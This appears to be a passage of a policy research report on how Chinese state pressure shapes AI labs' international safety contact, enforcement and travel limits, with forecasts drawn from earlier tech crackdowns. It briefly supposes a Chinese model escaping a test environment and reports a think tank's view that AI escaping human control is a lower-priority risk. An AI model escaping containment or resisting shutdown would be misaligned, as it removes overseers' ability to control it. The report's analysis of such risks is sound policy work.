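Trump and Xi met again in November at the Asia-Pacific economic summit in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). On 24 November, a Caixin column still described the dialogue's next session as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the session took place, so the September meeting is the latest on the public record.

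#### Did any lab take part?

None of the public accounts of the 2024 or 2026 talks mentions a Chinese lab as a participant. This is fairly good evidence that no lab took part in the 2024 Geneva talks, because the list of agencies is detailed. The evidence is weaker for September 2026, because the public summaries include little about who attended. Officials may also have consulted labs beforehand, as MOFCOM did when it drafted its export controls.

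An incident channel between Beijing and Washington would still depend on the labs. If a Chinese model escaped a test environment, the developer would probably notice first, and Beijing could warn Washington only if the developer reported it. If officials copied China's rules on reporting software vulnerabilities, a lab would tell a ministry, and the ministry would decide what to tell the Americans. The channel could then increase contact between the governments but give labs a reason not to talk to foreign testers directly.

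### Limits on travel

Reports that China restricts travel by AI experts go back to early 2025, but the evidence for them varies in quality.

| Reported limit | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: officials advise AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States | Press reports based on unnamed people | Moderate |
| Early 2025: some DeepSeek staff face restrictions on travel | Press reports based on unnamed people | Moderate |
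| Early 2026: two Manus founders cannot leave China during the review of the sale to Meta | Press reports about named people in a known case | Fairly strong |
| From early 2026: top AI staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies need approval to travel | Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources | Moderate |
| September 2026: some executives' spouses and children need approval too | Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources | Moderate |
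| From 15 September 2026: authorities can ban exit on grounds of industrial or technological security | Published regulation | Strong for the power, weak for its use on AI staff |

In the best-known report from 2025, The Wall Street Journal described official advice against travel, not a legal ban. It said that people who travelled anyway had to report their plans and brief officials afterwards. It also reported that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had declined an invitation to the Paris summit that February. Liang seldom appears in public even in China, so his refusal may have had nothing to do with the advice.

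Bloomberg's report of 28 September 2026 describes a much stricter system. According to a summary by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, agencies have told some founders and executives that close relatives need permission for even short trips abroad. Two of Bloomberg's sources said that several specialists had already received this notice, and officials reportedly plan to add more people to the list. The Korean site iNews24 gives the same account and adds that China has long restricted travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and managers of state-owned companies. Both sites rely on Bloomberg, so neither independently confirms its report.

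The new exit rules are the firmest evidence because the government published them. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that they allow exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to the country's industrial or technological security. No report links a ban under these rules to an AI lab. But officials who want to stop an engineer from travelling now have a legal basis they lacked in 2025.

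All these limits seem aimed at keeping technology and talent in China. Bloomberg's sources connected the tightening to the sale of Manus, and none of the accounts mentions safety meetings. Safety work would still suffer, because the engineers who know most about a model's dangerous abilities also know how to build it. An official who lets one of them discuss the risks in California can't easily be sure that they will discuss nothing else.

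Lab staff under a travel limit can still answer emails, join video calls or attend a conference in Shanghai. When China barred hackers from foreign contests, many still reported flaws to foreign companies from home. The restrictions also do not seem to cover everyone in the field. Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI took part in meetings in the United States in autumn 2026, after the exit rules took effect. They work on safety and policy and do not build frontier models, so officials are probably less concerned about them.

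### Direct contact between companies

Chinese and American labs now learn about each other through visits like Concordia's trip to the United States. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) relays a Politico report that a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in October and briefed technical staff there on China's approach to safety. Concordia also met technology companies in New York and Washington and appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted.

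According to Ng, the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow its development of advanced AI if the United States did the same. They also asked how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. Someone in regular contact with engineers at DeepSeek or Moonshot could answer the second question without an intermediary. Even a good intermediary who can pass on a lab's views cannot promise that the lab will delay a model.

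No Chinese lab is known to have exchanged safety tests with a foreign competitor. State pressure may not be the reason, since such exchanges are hard to arrange even within one country. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. Anthropic's September accusations also make it an unlikely partner for the seven Chinese companies it named.

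### Pressure from Washington

The US Commerce Department put Zhipu, now Z.ai, on its Entity List in January 2025, eight months after the company signed the Seoul commitments. The listing requires American suppliers to get a licence before sending the company controlled goods or technology. It does not forbid conversations, and published research is generally exempt. But a lawyer at an American lab might advise against sharing unpublished test methods with Z.ai, especially in cybersecurity or biology.

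Being added to the US Entity List probably disrupted Qihoo 360's security work in 2020, when the company almost stopped earning credits from Microsoft for reporting vulnerabilities. Z.ai, which is also on the list, did not withdraw in the same way. It answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, which DeepSeek and Alibaba did not, and wrote its risk framework with Concordia. But neither activity required an American company to send Z.ai anything.

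Washington added other kinds of pressure in autumn 2026. The United States and nine allies signed an agreement to secure the AI supply chain against China, and two Republican lawmakers reportedly opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI. The administration also considered making companies disclose when they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report that Maxwell cites.

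A disclosure rule could encourage or discourage safety work. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and if it had to explain that choice to the public, it might ask Alibaba for better evidence of safety. Or it might switch suppliers, which would leave Alibaba with one less foreign customer to reassure. Political hostility also makes contact riskier for the Chinese side, because an engineer who shares test results with Americans could look disloyal in Beijing.

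### Are state bodies replacing companies?

The campaign against internet companies suggests that labs under pressure will leave foreign contact to state bodies. But China also wants standing abroad, which suggests that officials will instead encourage labs to take part so that the country looks responsible. Attendance, signatures and joint papers give some evidence on both predictions.

| Measure | What happened | What it suggests |
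|---|---|---|
| Signatures on pledges run by foreign governments | One company in May 2024, three by February 2025 | Company contact widened from a very low base |
| Signatures on Chinese-run pledges | 17 companies in December 2024, five newcomers in July 2025, 13 companies in February 2026 | State-linked bodies became the main conveners |
| Attendance at government talks | Ministries in 2024; no lab reported in 2026 | No shift, since labs were absent from the start |
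| Attendance at scientists' meetings | Shanghai AI Lab prominent in July 2026 | State-backed institutes speak for the field |
| Joint papers | Z.ai with Concordia AI; Alibaba and DeepSeek staff with Chinese legal scholars | Companies address foreign readers, usually with Chinese partners |

State bodies have become more active. Since February 2025, China has presented a safety association to foreigners, founded an international organisation and resumed talks with Washington. This is mostly work that companies had never done. It would show that pressure shifted international contact from companies to the state only if companies' own contact had also declined, and they had so little to begin with that a decline would be hard to detect.

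The travel limits are the best evidence that pressure holds companies back, because they directly restrict private labs' founders and engineers. They could explain why intermediaries and institute directors attend meetings where one might expect a lab's own safety staff. However, they can't explain why Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer a written survey. Many Chinese labs may see little benefit in such contact, regardless of official pressure.

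China's wish for standing abroad has encouraged officials to leave legal room for cooperation. MOFCOM's draft export controls would automatically license some joint research and work on international standards. Officials would probably not have included this provision if they wanted to end such contact. The July 2025 commitments also call for companies to cooperate internationally, but do not specify which tests or exchanges would count.

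State-backed institutes have so far benefited most from the state's encouragement of foreign contact. Z.ai is the private lab with the most visible international record, but as a listed company with customers abroad, it has commercial reasons to take part. It also signed the safety commitments in Seoul before most of the official institutions existed. Its record is better evidence that a company can pursue foreign contact when it wants to than that the state encouraged it.

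For the next year or two, Chinese labs will probably keep signing general pledges, publishing papers in English and attending meetings in China. Their founders and leading engineers are likely to travel less. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia will probably hold most of the discussions abroad, and ministries will handle anything resembling a promise between countries.

Shared testing of unreleased models is the least likely form of cooperation, although it would be among the most useful. Under the draft export rules, a lab would need a licence to send a foreign institute the weights of a top model, but not to let the institute test the model through an API. The rules would therefore not be a good reason to refuse API testing, which also would not require any engineer to leave China.

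## How well does the earlier campaign predict what labs will do?

The 2020–2023 campaign is a better guide to how a lab will respond to an official order than to whether officials will give one. Ant, Alibaba and Didi all obeyed regulators, and an AI lab very probably would too. But regulators had tolerated Alibaba's exclusive dealing for five years, and an observer in 2019 had little reason to expect a record fine for it. What officials demand of AI labs will depend partly on how closely the labs in 2026 resemble internet companies in 2020.

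### What has stayed the same

The regulators and their methods have hardly changed. The CAC investigated Didi and is now investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. TechNode reports that when the CAC penalised three ByteDance products in April 2026 for missing AI labels, it told local offices to use summonses, rectification orders, formal warnings and stricter accountability for the staff responsible. Internet companies faced all of these in the earlier campaign. Companies also still inspect themselves, and MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) lists self-inspections by platforms among the methods of the 2026 campaign against AI misuse, along with technical screening and routine audits.

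Private founders still run several of the companies. Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek much as Jack Ma controlled Ant until January 2023. Officials know whom to summon, and a founder in this position can make a company comply almost overnight.

The labs are also exposed to foreign countries, but more through their customers than their shareholders. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese users pay little for text chatbots, so a growing share of the labs' revenue comes from abroad. They also report that companies planning to expand abroad often resist state investment, because a state shareholder can be a liability there. A lab therefore has a commercial reason to look independent of Beijing that a mainly domestic platform did not have.

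### What is different

Rivalry with the United States matters a great deal for frontier labs, though it had little to do with how Alibaba treated its merchants. The state would lose something it values if a penalty slowed DeepSeek down, so a penalty as disruptive as Didi's is less likely. The rivalry also makes officials more likely to restrict people, data and technology that could leave the country.

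The AI rivalry may affect penalties less than it seems to. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) interprets Xi's July speech as ranking stability ahead of short-term gains, because Beijing sees AI as a decade-long contest. On this view, officials would tolerate a delayed model more readily than one would expect given the rivalry.

Scarce talent also gives officials a reason to treat leading researchers gently and keep them in China. Internet companies kept their shops and apps running through mass lay-offs, but a frontier lab depends on far fewer people, many of whom could find work abroad. This makes personal fines like those on Didi's executives less likely and travel limits more likely.

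The labs' dependence on chips makes quiet compliance more likely and public penalties less necessary. People in the industry told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Labs still train frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class hardware, which they reach through partners outside China. Officials can favour a lab when they allocate domestic chips or approve imports, but they have less control over computers that a lab rents abroad. DeepSeek has reportedly begun developing its own chip for running finished models, according to the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026). If the chip works, officials will lose some of this leverage.

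The harms also differ. The platforms' merchants had already suffered losses when regulators acted, and they could report a platform that resumed its old practices. Nobody has yet suffered mass harm from a Chinese AI model, so no comparable group of victims can demand enforcement or notice whether a lab keeps its promises. This makes binding rules on severe risks less likely than the earlier campaign suggests, at least until such harm occurs.

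Webster suggests that officials may be content to wait because the best open Chinese models are roughly six months behind the American ones. Several Chinese experts told Webster that Americans would probably encounter any extraordinary danger first, and Beijing could then block the next open release or require a specific safeguard. But Webster also notes that American companies keep even their older models closed. A danger that arises when people modify downloaded weights could therefore appear first in a Chinese model, and officials could not recall the weights.

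Finally, many agencies share responsibility for frontier AI. The Asia Society lists the CAC, the NDRC, the industry, science and foreign ministries, both security ministries and the army. In the earlier campaign, the CAC alone was responsible for data security and acted within two days, while several agencies shared responsibility for platform workers, which led to little enforcement. If that pattern holds, as it roughly did in 2026, China will strictly enforce its rules on content and data, because the CAC is in charge of them, and do little about severe risks.

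### Four forecasts and how they did

The record of the earlier campaign supports at least four forecasts about AI labs. Nobody seems to have written them down in this form at the end of 2024, so checking them now is a more lenient test than checking predictions made in advance.

#### Pressure yields content compliance and little else

Companies put their effort where regulators check, and the CAC checks content before and after launch. This implied that in 2025 and 2026 official pressure would lead labs to do more filtering and labelling, but hardly any work on severe risks.

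That is close to what happened. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026) classifies the 2026 campaign as content moderation, even though its targets included model developers. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* summarises an interview in which the legal scholar Zhang Linghan says that China's frontier rules do not require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

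The exceptions are the safeguards that MiniMax, Z.ai and Moonshot added against cyberattacks, and only MiniMax's has a visible link to a regulator.

#### Favoured labs are spared

The summonses of September 2026 refuted the claim that regulators leave national champions alone. A more careful version of the claim is that officials may summon labs and visit their offices but will stop short of anything that slows a lab down, such as banning new users or blocking a listing.

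The careful version of the prediction has held so far. In July 2026, MOFCOM defended Moonshot against American accusations that the lab had built Kimi K3 by distilling American models (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). In early September, DeepSeek reportedly hired Citic Securities and three other underwriters to prepare a listing in Shanghai. A funding round before the listing would value the company at about 500 billion yuan, according to *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (Peng, 2026).

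The CAC's investigation became public on 22 September. Two weeks later, the press reported that DeepSeek was raising its second funding round (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). Ant's listing, by contrast, collapsed the day after its founder was summoned. DeepSeek's investors evidently did not expect the same to happen again. However, neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot has completed a listing, so officials have not yet made the decision that would best test this forecast.

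#### The state comes to require severe-risk management

Industry pledges came before China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If rules on severe risks followed the same path, there would probably be at least one binding duty to test for those risks or report them by the end of 2026.

TC260 has strengthened its advisory framework and set up a working group on AI safety, which could speed up national standards, according to AI Safety in China. The NDRC has promised a law. But none of the new documents requires labs to test models for severe risks before releasing them.

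Official language can also suggest more concern about losing control of AI than there is. MOFCOM explained the draft export controls by citing "the risk of losing control over technologies and their improper proliferation", according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The phrase seems to refer to who obtains a technology, not to a model that resists shutdown. AI Safety in China reports that, before Xi's speech, a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged that advanced AI might escape human control but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term.

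#### Security concerns make labs more secretive and less engaged abroad

If officials treated researchers at AI labs as they treated the hackers who entered foreign contests, the researchers would travel less, publish less and have fewer foreign contacts.

Officials reportedly widened the travel limits in 2026. But DeepSeek and Moonshot continued to publish weights, and both were expected to brief the UN Security Council in New York on 23 September, the day after news of the CAC's investigation broke. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face among the other participants. The article describes the plan for the meeting, not what the companies said there. Global Times, the Chinese state newspaper that published it, presented the invitation as a sign of China's commitment to global AI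 governance, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of keeping the labs out of sight. But Beijing can easily supervise a formal UN meeting, so it is weak evidence about unscripted contact between engineers.

Co-authorship of research papers shows a longer decline in contact. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that the share of machine-learning papers with international co-authors fell between 2020 and 2024, and links the fall to reduced collaboration between China and the United States. It cites Stanford figures showing that joint Chinese-American AI papers roughly quadrupled from 2010 to 2021 but grew only 2.1% in the final year. The slowdown began before DeepSeek and Moonshot existed, so pressure on those labs cannot have started it.

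| Forecast | What it implied for 2025–2026 | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content compliance and little else | More filtering and labelling; hardly any severe-risk work caused by officials | Two campaigns against AI misuse; F grades for risk assessment at all three Chinese companies in the 2026 index; some new cyber safeguards | Mostly right |
| Favoured labs are spared | No large fine, ban or blocked listing | The CAC summoned seven labs and investigated two; no known penalty | Right so far |
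| The state requires severe-risk management | At least one binding duty | Stronger warnings, a new advisory framework, a promised law | Not yet |
| Labs become secretive and disengage | Less travel, fewer foreign contacts, fewer open models | Wider travel limits; DeepSeek and Moonshot still open; Alibaba's newest flagship closed; UN invitation | Right on travel, mostly wrong on weights, unclear on contacts |

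All four forecasts can be right, because they concern different kinds of behaviour. Officials could spare DeepSeek a fine while keeping its engineers in China and requiring it to filter content. They could also write rules on severe risks while limiting what labs tell foreigners about the results.

The forecast of content compliance would be wrong if the state began to require labs to manage severe risks, but the reasoning behind it, that labs do what officials check, would still hold.

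### SenseTime as a second comparison

SenseTime may be a closer precedent than Alibaba or Didi, because it was an AI company from the start. It makes computer-vision systems, joined the national team in 2018 and has a state fund among its investors.

SenseTime was building ties abroad in the same year. In February it formed a research alliance with MIT, and it was the first company to join the university's Intelligence Quest, according to MIT News. In June it signed agreements with Nanyang Technological University, the telecom company Singtel and the national supercomputing centre in Singapore, according to the country's Economic Development Board.

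SenseTime's later partners were in mainland China and Hong Kong. The Chinese University of Hong Kong reports that it joined SenseTime, Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University in presenting a general vision model called INTERN in 2021. LabIndex, an online directory of AI labs, reports that SenseTime also develops the InternLM language models with Shanghai AI Lab, and that the lab uses SenseTime's computing clusters.

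The United States put SenseTime on its Entity List in 2019, between the foreign agreements and the INTERN project. The Wire China's *Banned But Not Broken* (2020) connects the listing to China's treatment of the Uighurs. The listing restricted SenseTime's access to American technology and made it an awkward partner for a foreign university, so it explains SenseTime's turn inwards at least as well as the company's ties to the Chinese state do. We also cannot tell from a few agreements how much of SenseTime's foreign work disappeared. Measuring that would require a yearly count of its papers and their foreign co-authors.

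There is little sign that state ties silenced the researchers around SenseTime. According to CUHK, the Hong Kong laboratory of SenseTime's founder, Tang Xiaoou, publishes more than 40 papers a year at leading conferences, although the laboratory is part of the university, not the company. Alibaba received its national title a year before SenseTime and later published the weights of many Qwen models. Companies with official favour have therefore been able to be open, at least when openness also suited them.

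Among today's labs, Z.ai most closely resembles SenseTime. It has state investors, it has been on the Entity List since January 2025, and it wrote its safety framework with a Chinese partner. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence joined the list two months later, according to Elmgren and colleagues. If SenseTime is a guide, labs in this position will keep publishing but will work increasingly with Chinese institutes, partly because of pressure from Washington.

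### The sceptics' case

Webster doubts that it is useful to ask when Beijing will crack down on open models. Observers have predicted a crackdown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but labs have kept releasing open models. Asking why the crackdown hasn't happened assumes there was good reason to expect it. One of Webster's professors made a similar complaint about American scholars who kept asking why China hadn't become democratic as it grew richer, which he compared to waiting for Godot.

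Other forecasts have done little better. In 2024 a major Communist Party meeting called for an "AI safety supervision system", and many observers expected a national institute that would test frontier models. The China AI Safety and Development Association followed instead, and it had no dedicated staff or budget in October 2025, according to Elmgren and colleagues. In July 2026 Trivium China thought Beijing might put stronger controls on open releases. MOFCOM's October draft did propose a licence for the most advanced models, but the licence would be automatic.

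Even a published draft is an unreliable guide to the final rules. In December 2025 Chinese regulators proposed rules on AI companions, chatbots that imitate a friend or partner. AI Safety in China reports that the final April 2026 version was softer overall but stricter on protecting children. MOFCOM's export controls could change just as much before they take effect.

Assuming that nothing will happen is also risky. Investors with a lot of money at stake misjudged the regulators in both directions. They expected Ant's listing to go ahead, and within six months they had become so pessimistic that Alibaba's shares rose on news of its fine.

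There are also very few major cases to learn from. Ant, Alibaba and Didi all complied, which looks like a firm pattern. But suppose that only 37% of companies in their position would comply. Three companies chosen at random would still all comply about one time in twenty:

0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05

Three cases alone therefore cannot rule out a rate that low. The companies were also not chosen at random, and they faced regulators in the same political period. It is still reasonable to expect labs to comply, mainly because the CAC can block or withdraw their services. But there is no completed case to show whether a favoured lab gets a lighter penalty for a serious offence in its AI work.

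The hardest problem is that outsiders see little of what labs and officials say to each other. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, lab leaders told Graylin and colleagues that nobody in government had pressed them to close their models. That same month, the press reported that officials were talking to several large companies about limiting foreign access. Graylin and colleagues offer three explanations: the labs were not yet involved, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general move to closed models. The October draft fits the third explanation best but does not rule out the others.

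Companies that follow informal official advice also leave no public record. The CAC reportedly advised Didi to delay its listing, and this became known because Didi ignored the advice. Had Didi waited, outsiders might never have learned about it. The known cases therefore probably make official intervention look rarer and harsher than it is. The forecast that state pressure will produce content compliance and little else may also look more accurate than it is, because a lab could be testing for severe risks at an official's request and reporting the results only to the government.
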